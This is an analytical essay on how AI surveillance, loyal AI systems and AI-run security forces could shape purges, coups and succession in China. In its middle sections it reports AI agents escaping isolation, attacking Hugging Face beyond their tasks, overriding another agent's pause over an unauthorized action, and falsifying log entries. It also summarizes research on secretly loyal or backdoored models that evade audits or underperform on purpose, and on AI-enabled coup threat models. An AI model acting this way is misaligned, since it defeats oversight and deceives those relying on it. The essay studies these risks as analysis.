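Officially, no one is exempt from investigation. In 2025 the commission opened cases against 181 senior officials whom the party manages centrally, according to *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (Yang, 2026). It had announced only 65 such investigations by early January, according to *No official exempt in anti-graft fight* (Yang, 2026), so it apparently also chooses which cases to make public.

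Li does not say whether the platforms hold records on Politburo members or Xi. Inspectors have no obvious way to bring a case against Xi, so they are unlikely to search his family's bank accounts without his permission. His colleagues probably have much less protection. If so, the system gives a leader information he can use to strip his coalition of power, but gives the coalition no equivalent information about him.

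### Twenty plotters among 100,000 officials

Software that predicts disloyalty gives each person a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a person becomes a suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also many innocent people, who come to resent the regime. Raising it spares innocent people but lets more real opponents go undetected.

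Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this choice. Real threats are rare, people learn to avoid the signals the software looks for, and lower officials distort the data to please their superiors. Rulers therefore tend to tighten controls until the backlash becomes dangerous and then loosen them abruptly, as China did with its covid restrictions in late 2022.

They are writing about ordinary citizens, but the arithmetic also applies to elites. Suppose 20 of 100,000 officials are plotting against the leader. A test that flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of everyone else would flag about 20 plotters and 1,000 other people, so a flagged official would have only a 2% chance of being a plotter. A real test would probably be worse, because there have been few palace plots to train it on. If it caught 80% of plotters and cleared 95% of everyone else, it would flag 16 plotters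 and about 5,000 other people.

False positives are less of an obstacle for a leader watching his elite than for one watching a whole population. An inspectorate that opens a million cases a year can investigate all 1,020 people flagged by a first test. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would narrow them to about 20 plotters and ten others. But a second test that used the same phone and bank records would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

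The consequences of error are also different. If the system misses one circle of plotters, the leader could lose his post, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But he would then investigate innocent people who run ministries, provinces and garrisons. If the investigation frightened 2% of those 1,000 innocent officials into plotting, it would double the number of plotters.

The same test works far better after a human tip. Suppose an informer names 50 officials, of whom five are plotting. The test flags the five and, on average, fewer than one of the others, so more than 90% of its flags are correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly distinguish confirming the identity of a known suspect, which AI does well, from searching a population for unknown ones. A leader with good software would therefore still need informers, and the main risk to plotters would still be that one of them informs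 on the rest.

### When most of the flags are correct

Corruption is different because it is common. The table compares the 20 plotters with an invented case in which 40,000 of the 100,000 officials have broken financial rules. The test is 99% accurate in both cases.

| | Plotting | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty officials | 20 | 40,000 |
| Guilty officials flagged | 20 | 39,600 |
| Innocent officials flagged | 1,000 | 600 |
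| Share of flags that are correct | 2% | 98.5% |

If a test for corruption were only 90% accurate, 86% of the officials it flagged would be corrupt. Zhejiang's reported verification rate of 73% would fit a province where violations are common, although Xiong does not say what inspectors counted as verified.

Inspectors could not pursue all 40,200 flagged officials. If they opened 5,000 cases a year, somebody would have to choose which one in eight to investigate. Suppose 2,000 of the officials belong to a rival faction and are no more corrupt than anyone else. The test would flag about 800 of them. Inspectors could open cases against all 800 with less than a sixth of their yearly capacity, and they would hardly ever need to invent evidence. Whoever chose which flags to pursue could therefore destroy the faction, even though auditors would find the software accurate and unbiased.

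The party's rules give that person even more choice. Revised disciplinary rules hold officials more accountable for offences by their subordinates, according to China Leadership Monitor. Inspectors also punish poor performance, such as failing to carry out party directives or holding too many meetings, so an official who has never taken a bribe may still be punished for missing a target. MacroPolo (2022) found that poor-performance cases had come to outnumber those for financial corruption.

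### Did Xi's inspectors choose by faction?

It is hard to tell whether inspectors have targeted particular factions, because researchers can't see whom the party could have punished but didn't. *Weapons of the Powerful* (Zhu and Zhang, 2017) compared the informal power of current provincial leaders with that of their predecessors, and found that competition between them could increase investigations of senior officials by up to 20%. This is evidence that provincial leaders use corruption cases against rivals, but not that Xi does.

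Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, found that officials with personal ties to Xi appeared to escape investigation, whereas ties to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee gave no special protection. The first finding suggests favouritism, unless Xi's associates were more honest. But a purge aimed at rival networks should have hit the other leaders' associates harder than officials with no such ties, and the second finding shows only that those associates were not protected. Lorentzen and Lu concluded that the campaign was largely a real attempt to reduce corruption.

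The fall of so many officers whom Xi himself had promoted suggests that ties to him have protected generals much less since then. This counts against the idea that he spares his own people and attacks everyone else's, though he may have come to see some of his own people as a new faction.

None of this research tests cases that AI selected. In principle, AI could make the question much easier to answer, because the system's logs would show which officials it flagged but inspectors left alone. The leader's colleagues could use that list to check whether he was protecting his friends, so he has a good reason to keep it from them.

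### Files, missing records and the inspectorate

Evidence of an official's corruption can be more valuable as a threat than as grounds for prosecution. Zhang Yi, the inspector in Ningxiang, said the main purpose of Zero Trust was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. An official saved in this way keeps his post but knows that inspectors could reopen his case. Whoever controls the file could demand his vote in the Central Committee or his silence about a plot. A leader could hold his coalition together this way for years. A faction that obtained the same files could use them to recruit officials, who could not report the approach without exposing their own offences.

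Officials respond by leaving fewer records. Li's report describes bribes paid as future returns, shares that other people hold for an official and jobs in business after he leaves office. In 2025 the commission issued a guide to gathering evidence in such cases. Plotters can also avoid leaving records by meeting in person, passing messages through relatives and leaving their phones at home. Software might treat a missing record as suspicious, but an official who leaves his phone at home could be planning a coup, hiding a bribe or having an affair. A missing record becomes weaker evidence of a plot as more officials avoid leaving records for other reasons.

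Data systems still make a plot harder to hide once investigators suspect one member. They can search years of records of his calls, payments and meetings and find his associates within days. Plotters therefore have more reason to act quickly after the first arrest, and a leader has more reason to arrest several people at once.

These systems also make the inspectorate worth capturing. Zhang Shengmin, a deputy secretary of the commission, was promoted to vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which ORCA's *China's Anti-Corruption Work Is Set to Get Even More Intense* (2026) takes as a sign of the inspectorate's importance. The party knows that inspectors can be corrupt, and in 2025 it opened cases against 4,119 of them and detained 313. Those figures could mean that the party polices its inspectors strictly, that many of them sell their influence, or both.

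A faction that controlled the inspectorate could protect its friends without tampering with the software, by quietly dropping their names from the list of flagged officials. Removing 100 names from a list of 40,200 would shorten it by a quarter of one per cent. The leader would probably not notice, especially if he had no other source of information. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, point out that a government which depends on its security services for information lets them pursue their own agendas. Bo Xilai's reliance on his police chief in Chongqing was a local example.

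Outside supervision is often weak as well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems that governments use on their populations, in countries from the United States to China. It found that centralized systems under executive control often faced no formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions.

Xi could ask a separate body to record every search and every flag that inspectors decided not to pursue. This would make it harder for the inspectorate to protect its friends, but the separate body would then also hold a list of compromised officials. It would be safer for inspectors to verify the flags and then draw their cases at random, because nobody could then promise to protect an official or single out a faction. Xi is unlikely to agree to this, because he would have to give up the same power himself.

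## Can an AI system be made loyal, and to whom

A leader who cannot trust his inspectors may hope for an AI system that answers only to him. Loyalty here does not require feelings, only that the system serve one person or institution when orders conflict, including in situations nobody tested. Its builders must therefore decide whether it serves Xi Jinping, whoever chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), or the Chinese Communist Party as a whole. The three versions would behave alike on an ordinary day, but they would differ if the Central Committee voted to remove Xi and he ordered the system to arrest the committee's members.

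### Fewer people to persuade

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI that outperforms the best human experts could in three ways reduce the number of people needed to seize power.

The first is singular loyalty, in which a system openly obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it belongs to. Soldiers and officials could restrain a ruler by refusing orders, and replacing them with machines removes that restraint. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under foreign threat hurriedly buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority if they conflict. China has largely settled that question in the chairman's favour. Engineers who built a system to obey him above everyone else would be following the rules,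 so nobody would have to conspire. Singular loyalty therefore mainly helps a sitting leader take over, but it could help plotters who obtained the chairman's post or credentials.

An AI system has a secret loyalty when it secretly serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. This suits a faction better because it could spare the plotters from recruiting officers. Senior people inside a developer are the most likely source. *AI Integrity* (2026) also names executives as a source, and ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks on a model to carry out because they require inside access. A Chinese official who supervised a military AI laboratory would have that access.

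The disloyal systems need not be a majority. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a secretly loyal tenth of a force could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing during the crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which uncommitted officers wait to see who is winning. Programming military systems to stand still whenever authority was in dispute would favour whoever moved first, though an engineer might think it safe. If the systems defended the sitting leader whatever the Central Committee decided, they would make it easier for him to overthrow his coalition.

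The third route is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons. It could matter even if the army had no AI. An office with sole use of a very good planning system could work out which generals would give in and in what order to arrest them, while its rivals relied on their own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warns that power could build up unnoticed in this way inside companies that keep their best systems for their own use. Such secrecy would be normal in a Chinese military institute.

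Each of these makes the others easier. A laboratory chief whose AI workforce obeyed only him would not need a human accomplice to make later systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could then give his rivals bad advice.

### Remedies that need somebody to say no

Forethought applies its account of the danger to any political system. It describes its remedies as "specific to democratic nations", though many of the principles apply more broadly. The table matches the main remedies with their nearest Chinese counterparts.

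| Remedy | Nearest counterpart in China | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | Competing state companies and military institutes | A disloyal supplier or its patron |
| Several people must approve orders to large forces | Commander and commissar, or a full CMC | A faction, and the leader if he cannot override it |
| Different teams build, check and approve a model | Teams from the army, the discipline inspectors and state security | A disloyal developer |
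| An off-switch that works independently of the model | A switch in the hands of another party body | Whoever is using the machines |
| Machines refuse illegal orders, and courts can veto them | None that binds the leader | Subordinates at most |
| Disclosure to legislators, outside experts and the press | Secret reports to superiors | Only people below the reader |

The party could easily buy from several suppliers, but as Forethought points out, this gives no protection if they all build on one developer's AI. That could happen in China if one model became the obvious choice. The suppliers could also do little to resist a leader who gave them all the same instruction.

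China has long split military command between a commander and a commissar. Forethought suggests either placing small groups of autonomous weapons under separate junior officers or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. Either arrangement could stop a general who had joined a plot, but not a leader who can dismiss the people whose approval he needs, and Xi has shown that he can dismiss them.

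Checks inside a single organization are the easiest for a single-party state to copy, because they don't need a free press or an independent court. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to a company's best systems, and a team and a board to supervise their use. Forethought proposes recording a digital fingerprint of each approved model in several safe places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered it. The party could give those records to rival bodies, which could then check whether a model had changed since its approval, but not whom it served at the time. A company's board can also turn to an outside government, whereas no Chinese body is outside the party.

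A rule that machines must refuse illegal orders is much weaker when no court can rule against the general secretary. Engineers would have to choose between the party's ban on arbitrary personal decisions and its demand that members uphold Xi's core position. Forethought also raises the possibility of barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. A party-state could adopt this rule without a court, and it would hinder both plotters and the leader. But the party has used its army against domestic opponents before, and its leaders would probably want to keep that option.

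Most of the remedies that would still work in China protect the leader from everyone else. Forethought hopes that powerful people will accept limits while none of them knows who would win a seizure of power. A sitting general secretary probably expects that he would win. His colleagues have more reason to demand limits, but they would have to do so while he still needed their help, before the AI systems were ready.

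### How often auditors find a hidden objective

Several of these remedies assume that someone can discover whom a system serves. Researchers have tested this by training hidden behaviors into models and challenging auditors to find them.

Human auditors have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. A planning system secretly loyal to someone else could harm a leader in the same way, by giving him poor plans at the critical moment.

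Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and succeeded if any of the ten was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

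These rates could be too low or too high for a real audit. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed less artificially. The scoring was also generous, because a second AI model that knew the right answer marked the guesses, while party inspectors would have ten guesses without being told which, if any, was right.

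In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) adapted three sizes of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be secretly loyal to one politician. Under narrow conditions, the adapted models encouraged users to take extreme action on the politician's behalf. They did so in about 70% of the intended conversations and almost never for anyone else. Auditors tried five standard questioning techniques and collected 30 answers with each. Up to 17% of answers exposed the loyalty when the auditors knew the politician's name, but none did when they didn't, even if they knew the conditions that brought it out.

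The 17% is a share of answers, not audits, and five revealing answers out of 30 would be enough for an inspector who recognized them. A leader who already suspects particular people therefore has an advantage over an auditor with no suspect in mind. His inspectors could test a model for loyalty to each member of the Politburo in turn. But they would miss a plotter who was not on the list, and the head of the inspectorate would have to let them test for loyalty to himself. One of the other models that Lamerton and Roger trained revealed nothing even to auditors who had the right name.

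Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished product. An AI monitor that read samples of the data picked out planted examples, so inspectors would gain more from access to a developer's records.

The 70% figure is a problem for a plotter too. If his coup depended on three systems, each with an independent 70% chance of working, all three would work about a third of the time. Copies of one system would be more likely to succeed or fail together, but he could not rehearse the coup with them to find out which would happen.

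### Disobedience without a plotter

AI systems can also exceed their orders when nobody has tampered with their loyalty. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, by asking them to break into practice software. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

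The agents also took orders from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because an action was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In an army that used such agents, a false order could spread from machine to machine without passing through any officer.

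OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what that meant. A security alert led the company to discover the problem on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. Officers who fear their leader might pass on such warnings even more slowly. Logs would not necessarily help the leader either, since agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

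None of this shows that the agents wanted power or were secretly loyal to someone. They were told to hack as part of the test, OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The investigators had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. But the incident was not unique. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent more such cases.

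A ruler could therefore get rid of every disloyal engineer and still have machines that pursue his goals in ways he has forbidden. If he told a system to prevent unauthorized troop movements near the capital, it might also block the brigade he had summoned to rescue him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the people who control very advanced AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. The first could lead to the second, since, as Forethought notes, someone might carry out a coup with AI that only appeared obedient and then lose power to it.

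### From Western tests to Chinese command systems

No comparable public test of a Chinese military system seems to exist. The audit findings apply best to systems built on large language models, which the Chinese military has tried to buy. Lamerton and Roger worked with a Chinese model, and Sheshadri and colleagues built versions of theirs from Qwen, which is also Chinese. Whoever owns such a model, questioning it shows only how it answers those questions. The percentages apply much less well, because they varied greatly with the training method and with what the auditors knew.

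The army could also check some things that the auditors in these experiments could not, since it can demand a supplier's training records. It can also keep a system on a closed network and confine it to one narrow task. But secrecy limits how many people can examine the system, and an officer who approved it has reason to hide its failures.

The July incident is relevant only to agents that can plan and use other software, not to programs that recognize faces or guide missiles. But OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so the Chinese army might not need to develop such agents itself.

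### Would loyal machines free the ruler?

If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler might not need anyone's consent. Forethought argues that he could even replace the allies who helped him take power.

A few battalions have been enough in past coups if other forces stayed out, so a similarly sized force of machines in the capital might be enough, even if the rest of the army were not automated. China is not known to have such a force, but it could acquire one, so its current absence gives the ruler's colleagues no lasting protection.

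The machines would also have to obey him in a crisis unlike any they had faced. For the reasons above, an audit could not make him confident that they would. It would also be hard to stage a realistic test without alarming the people he meant to replace.

He would still have to trust the engineers, technicians and suppliers who could alter the machines or cut off their power. He might eventually have AI systems maintain and inspect one another, but then he would have to believe their reports about themselves.

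The ruler would still depend on people, though on far fewer of them, and some would be keyholders who could demand a lot in return for their cooperation. This should give his colleagues little comfort, because a ruler who needs a dozen engineers instead of a hundred generals still doesn't need the Politburo.

### Steering one suspicious man

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one suspicious man. He compares such an AI to Sejanus, the commander of the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard, who controlled the information that reached the emperor and came close to ruling in his place.

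Harari's argument assumes that information and decisions converge on one person, which describes China's military command well. It also assumes that this person has no good way to check the AI system's reports, which is less certain. Xi has several security and discipline bodies that compete for his attention, and they could contradict a false report unless they all relied on the same model.

The weakest step is the assumption that something steers the ruler in a consistent direction. An AI system with its own aims could do so, but the July agents pursued a test result rather than political influence. A system that flattered a ruler's suspicions might lead him to purge loyal men, but nobody would have chosen the victims and no one in particular would gain. The remaining possibility is a system secretly loyal to a human rival, who would steer the ruler through it, much as Sejanus steered his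 ruler in person.

Suspicion makes a ruler easier to steer, but it may also lead him to distrust the system and look for a second source. According to one ancient account, Tiberius turned on Sejanus after receiving a letter from his sister-in-law.

It is harder to judge whether dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" to autonomous AI as democracies, because its power escapes any state's control. That supports Harari's view that dictators are not safe, but not his claim that they are in greater danger. Harari is probably right that deceiving one man is easier than deceiving a president, a legislature, the courts and the press, so long as those institutions do not all rely on the same AI system.

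### Is the loyalty only an act?

Another objection is that a model can't be loyal to anyone because it only produces the behaviour that its training rewarded. The audit experiments seem to support this, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to play a fictitious AI system with a particular flaw, so the hidden behaviours were part of a role.

An AI system's loyalty can have real effects even if it is only a performance. If software opens a gate for the wrong man, he gets in whether or not the software cared about him. Hugging Face had to deal with intruders regardless of their inner states, if they had any.

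The objection is more useful as a warning that a model's loyalty may be unreliable. A guard's loyalty usually rests on things that outlast any particular order, such as his career, his family or years of shared danger. Researchers have observed a model's loyalty only in the situations they tested, and even there Lamerton and Roger's models failed to show it about 30% of the time. A leader and a plotter would both rely on behaviour that might not appear in a real coup.

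A ruler also has fewer ways to restore an AI system's loyalty than a person's. He can promise a wavering general money or threaten to ruin him, and the general will take this into account even in situations neither man foresaw. He cannot bribe or threaten a model in this way. If it begins to obey someone else, he has to retrain it, shut it down or send soldiers to the data centre, and he needs people who will still take his orders to do any of these.

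## Succession when security forces depend on AI

If engineers build security systems that obey only the leader, somebody has to decide whom those systems will obey after he dies. Dictators have reason to put off that decision because it comes close to naming an heir.

### The heir problem

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the crown-prince problem. An heir's position gives him followers and resources that he could use against the ruler. He also has reasons to act early, because he would rule for longer and the ruler could replace him while he waits. But naming no heir is also risky. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman 2023) explains that allies who expect a dangerous scramble after the ruler's death may remove him early to avoid it.

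The economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1987 that monarchies had found an answer to the problem of succession by letting the eldest son inherit. Everyone knows whom to support, and the son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die. Suppose a ruler has ten years to live and his heir expects to rule until the age of 80. A 60-year-old heir would get 20 years in power by seizing it now and ten by waiting. If he has an even chance of still being the heir in ten years, waiting gives him an average of five years in power, so a coup offers him more if its chance of success is above 25%. For a 45-year-old heir, the threshold is 36%.

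If the ruler often discards heirs, and each has only a one-in-five chance of lasting, those figures drop to 10% and 14%. The numbers are invented and leave out the consequences of a failed coup, but they illustrate why a ruler who purges his heirs makes the next one more dangerous. Mao discarded Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and Deng Xiaoping discarded Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Giving an heir early access to AI-run forces would increase the danger by making a coup more likely to succeed.

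An heir can also protect the ruler, because other challengers have to defeat the heir as well. Konrad and Mui (2017) call this the barrier effect in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*. But those challengers may decide to act before the heir grows stronger. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, cite Zimbabwe, where the army removed Robert Mugabe after he appeared to be preparing his wife to succeed him. They also describe how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but remained chair of the security council. The successor took that post too during protests in January 2022.

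Researchers disagree about whether succession rules make rulers safer. Frantz and Stein's *Countering Coups* (2017) finds that such rules reduce coup attempts, even with a method meant to separate the effect of the rules from whatever led dictators to adopt them. Sharman suspects instead that rulers adopt the rules when they are already safe. He estimated the risk of a coup in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. Perhaps only rulers who already feel safe can risk naming an heir. Lee's undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (2026), finds formal heirs in place only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023.

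### When a leader dies in office

Authoritarian leaders who have ruled for at least 20 years are more likely to die in office than to fall to a coup. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 31% of such leaders died in office and coups removed 10% in authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Xi Jinping will have led the Chinese Communist Party for 20 years in November 2032, if he stays that long.

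Autocratic regimes usually survive when a leader dies naturally in office. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* reports two researchers' work on all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, compared with 43% and 32% after other kinds of exit. Coups took place in 6% of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32% when leaders left in other ways. The researchers think the surviving elite usually unites behind a successor because infighting would endanger everyone's privileges.

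A regime can survive a leader's death even while the remaining leaders arrest one another. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin and the Chinese regime outlived Mao, so both count as cases of regime survival, although a purge followed within months of Stalin's death and within weeks of Mao's. *Institutions as Insurance*, a working paper, examines what happened to the successors after 59 deaths in office. Successors lost power irregularly in 6.7% of cases where the country had an established succession procedure and 44.8% of cases where it did not. Those percentages correspond to about 2 of 30 successors and 13 of 29, so a few cases could change them substantially. Countries with established procedures probably also differ from the others in ways that help their leaders survive.

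In a single-party regime, a committee can choose the successor, so succession does not depend on a royal birth, but the committee's members are usually the candidates. A personal dictatorship may have no committee that anyone respects. In the study of 79 leaders' deaths, 22% of highly personalized regimes collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of regimes with a strong party or other institution.

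A ruling party may be better at preserving the regime than at keeping succession peaceful. *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (Meng, 2017) found in global data from 1946 to 2015 that having a ruling party did not strongly predict peaceful succession. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) found that African autocracies that formally made the vice-president the successor were more likely to change leaders peacefully. Naming someone without a power base did not help. China has a strong party, but its leader has gathered unusual personal power and has no designated successor, so neither the 6% nor the 22% describes it well.

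### China before the 2027 congress

Xi is 73. The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027, and Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades* predicts that he will secure another five-year term. The party has set the number of delegates at 2,360 and wants their election finished by the end of June, according to HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화*. Delegate candidates who fail the political vetting are disqualified, regardless of their other merits. The party constitution sets no term limit for the general secretary, and the legislature removed the two-term limit on the state presidency in 2018. The legislature will decide separately in 2028 whether Xi remains president.

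On 24 November 2026 the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai and a Politburo member (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). China-watchers had named him as a potential successor (Zhuang, *Key Chinese Communist Party figure placed under corruption probe as purge escalates*), and Jianli Yang suggests that this may have been his greatest liability (*Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, 2026). The timing is consistent with this, but the party has not specified what Chen did, and Yang allows that he may have been corrupt. Two of the three other Politburo members to fall since 2022 were generals, who were never likely heirs.

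Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice-premier, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. The China specialist Xulio Ríos considers him worth watching but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him, according to EFE's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). Deng Yuwen, in *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, expects no generally recognized candidate before the congress. He points to officials born in the 1970s who are taking over provincial governments, such as Zhu Junmin, the acting mayor of Shanghai, born in 1972. By Tullock's reasoning, Zhu would be a more patient heir than Ding, but he is still far from the Standing Committee, from which the Central Committee must choose the general secretary.

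### What the rules leave open

If China's president dies, the vice-president succeeds him under the state constitution. The vice-president is now Han Zheng, who left the party leadership in 2022. The presidency carries little power of its own and is less important than the chairmanship of the state Central Military Commission (CMC), for which the constitution provides no automatic successor. The full legislature elects the CMC chairman, and it normally meets once a year.

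The Central Committee would choose a new general secretary and party CMC chairman. The party constitution does not name an acting leader, set a deadline for the election or say who should convene the Politburo if the general secretary, who is responsible for convening it, is dead. It also does not say who can declare a general secretary too ill to rule, so a leader in a coma would keep all his posts until the Central Committee acted. The party may have unpublished internal rules for these cases.

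Clear succession rules might not determine who takes power either. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over, but power passed to the prime minister. Good Authority describes the handover as seamless. The elite apparently agreed on a successor and ignored the constitution.

China's leaders might find it harder to agree. Without Xi, the Standing Committee would have six members, who could split three against three. Zhang Shengmin would be the only person left on the Central Military Commission, with no chairman to approve a meeting. When Mao died in 1976, Hua Guofeng was already the party's first vice-chairman, but nobody holds an equivalent post today.

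### A hypothetical 72 hours

In this hypothetical scenario, AI systems run the gates, cameras and drones of the leadership compound in Beijing, and pass orders to crewless vehicles belonging to the garrison and the armed police. At three on a Monday morning, the general secretary has a stroke. He lies unconscious until noon and then dies. Only his doctors, a few guards and two aides know. He has named no heir, and two members of the Standing Committee want his job.

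The table compares three ways of controlling the systems. In the third, five Politburo members each hold a digital key, and any three of them can together authorize an order.

| | Bound to the leader in person | Held by his office and guards | Split among five Politburo members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can issue orders? | Nobody, unless someone uses his credentials | The head of his office and the guard commander | Any three keyholders |
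| Who can block them? | Officials who can cancel his credentials | Either man, if he can lock the other out | Any three who refuse |
| Who can pretend he is alive? | The people at his bedside | The office | The same people, but they gain no command over the machines |
| What happens if orders conflict? | The machines keep to his last instructions | It depends on how engineers ranked the two accounts | The machines wait for three keys |
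| Likely result | Deadlock, or seizure from the bedside | A fast transfer or a fast seizure | Orderly transfer if three agree, otherwise deadlock |

If the AI systems accept orders only from the leader in person, the hours before his death are the most dangerous. An aide at the bedside could approve an order with the unconscious leader's face and fingerprint, and with a cloned voice if the system also requires one. In Mao's last months, his nephew relayed his words to the Politburo, whose members could at least wonder whether the words were really Mao's. A system that checked only credentials would carry out the aide's order even if the leader had never given it.

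After a leader dies, the people at his bedside could use his credentials to command his forces. Engineers could limit this danger by making the leader confirm his identity every 24 hours, which would give those people at most a day. Requiring confirmation every six hours would leave them less time, but a living leader could then lose control of his forces during a long surgery.

Within days of a leader's death, the Central Committee might have elected a new general secretary, but the AI-run security forces still would not accept his orders. If his predecessor's last order was to keep all troops out of central Beijing, the machines might go on blocking soldiers the new leader had summoned. Rivals would then compete for control of the office that can reset the credentials. In 1953 Stalin's colleagues divided his powers among themselves while he was dying. If their security forces had depended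 on such machines, they would have needed the help of a similar office to put the division into effect.

If the leader's office and guards control the systems, orders can continue without a break. The office already sends out documents and answers calls in his name, so it could hide his death more easily than anyone else. North Korea kept Kim Jong Il's death secret for about two days in 2011, much longer than China's leaders had hidden Mao's. An AI-generated video message might keep the secret longer, but it would not satisfy a colleague who insisted on seeing the leader in person.

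The head of the General Office could use this time to arrange an orderly transfer by telling the whole Standing Committee at once, keeping the gates open and putting the machines under whomever the Central Committee elected. He could instead invite his rivals to an urgent meeting and lock them in. Wang Dongxing used his control of the compound to help Hua in 1976. But Cai Qi, who directs the General Office today, sits on the Standing Committee, so anyone in his position could seek the top post himself.

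Control of the guards did not save Beria in 1953, and this arrangement would be even weaker if the head of the office and the guard commander supported different candidates. An AI system that obeys the first valid order would favour whoever learned of the leader's death first. In China that could be the guard commander, since he usually oversees the leaders' medical care. If the system obeys the latest order, the two men could keep reversing each other's orders. If it shuts down, the side with more armed men in the building has the advantage.

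Requiring three of five people to sign each order makes it much less useful to hide the leader's death, because the machines no longer act on the leader's approval. Any two groups of three would share a member, so the machines would receive contradictory orders only if somebody signed both. If two signatures were enough, rival pairs could send the garrison and the armed police against each other.

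Requiring more keys makes deadlock more likely. Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 60% chance of supporting one candidate and otherwise supports the other. If three keys are required, one side always has enough, but if four are required, there is a 58% chance that neither side does. An even number of keyholders can also split equally. In 1976 the Standing Committee had two members on each side, so if those four had held the keys and three were required, neither side could have used the machines, and Hua would still have needed Wang Dongxing's guards.

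The split would have suited Malenkov and Khrushchev better in 1953. If Beria had been one of five keyholders, three of the others could have locked him out without recruiting any generals. But the keyholders need a secure way to reach agreement. If they meet in one room, anyone who captures it may be able to force three of them to sign. Meeting by video avoids that risk, but they cannot be sure the faces they see are real.

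Of the three arrangements, splitting control among five keyholders gives the best chance of an orderly transfer, provided that the keyholders have separate guards and a bare majority of three is enough to exercise control. It would work less well if one patron had chosen all five.

### Why a leader may leave it unclear

A living leader has good reason to reject the split, because three colleagues who could command the machines after his death might be able to command them against him now. Engineers could make the keys work only after he died, but then somebody would have to certify the death, and plotters could certify it falsely. A sensor on his body could detect his death instead, but he would also have to trust whoever maintained it.

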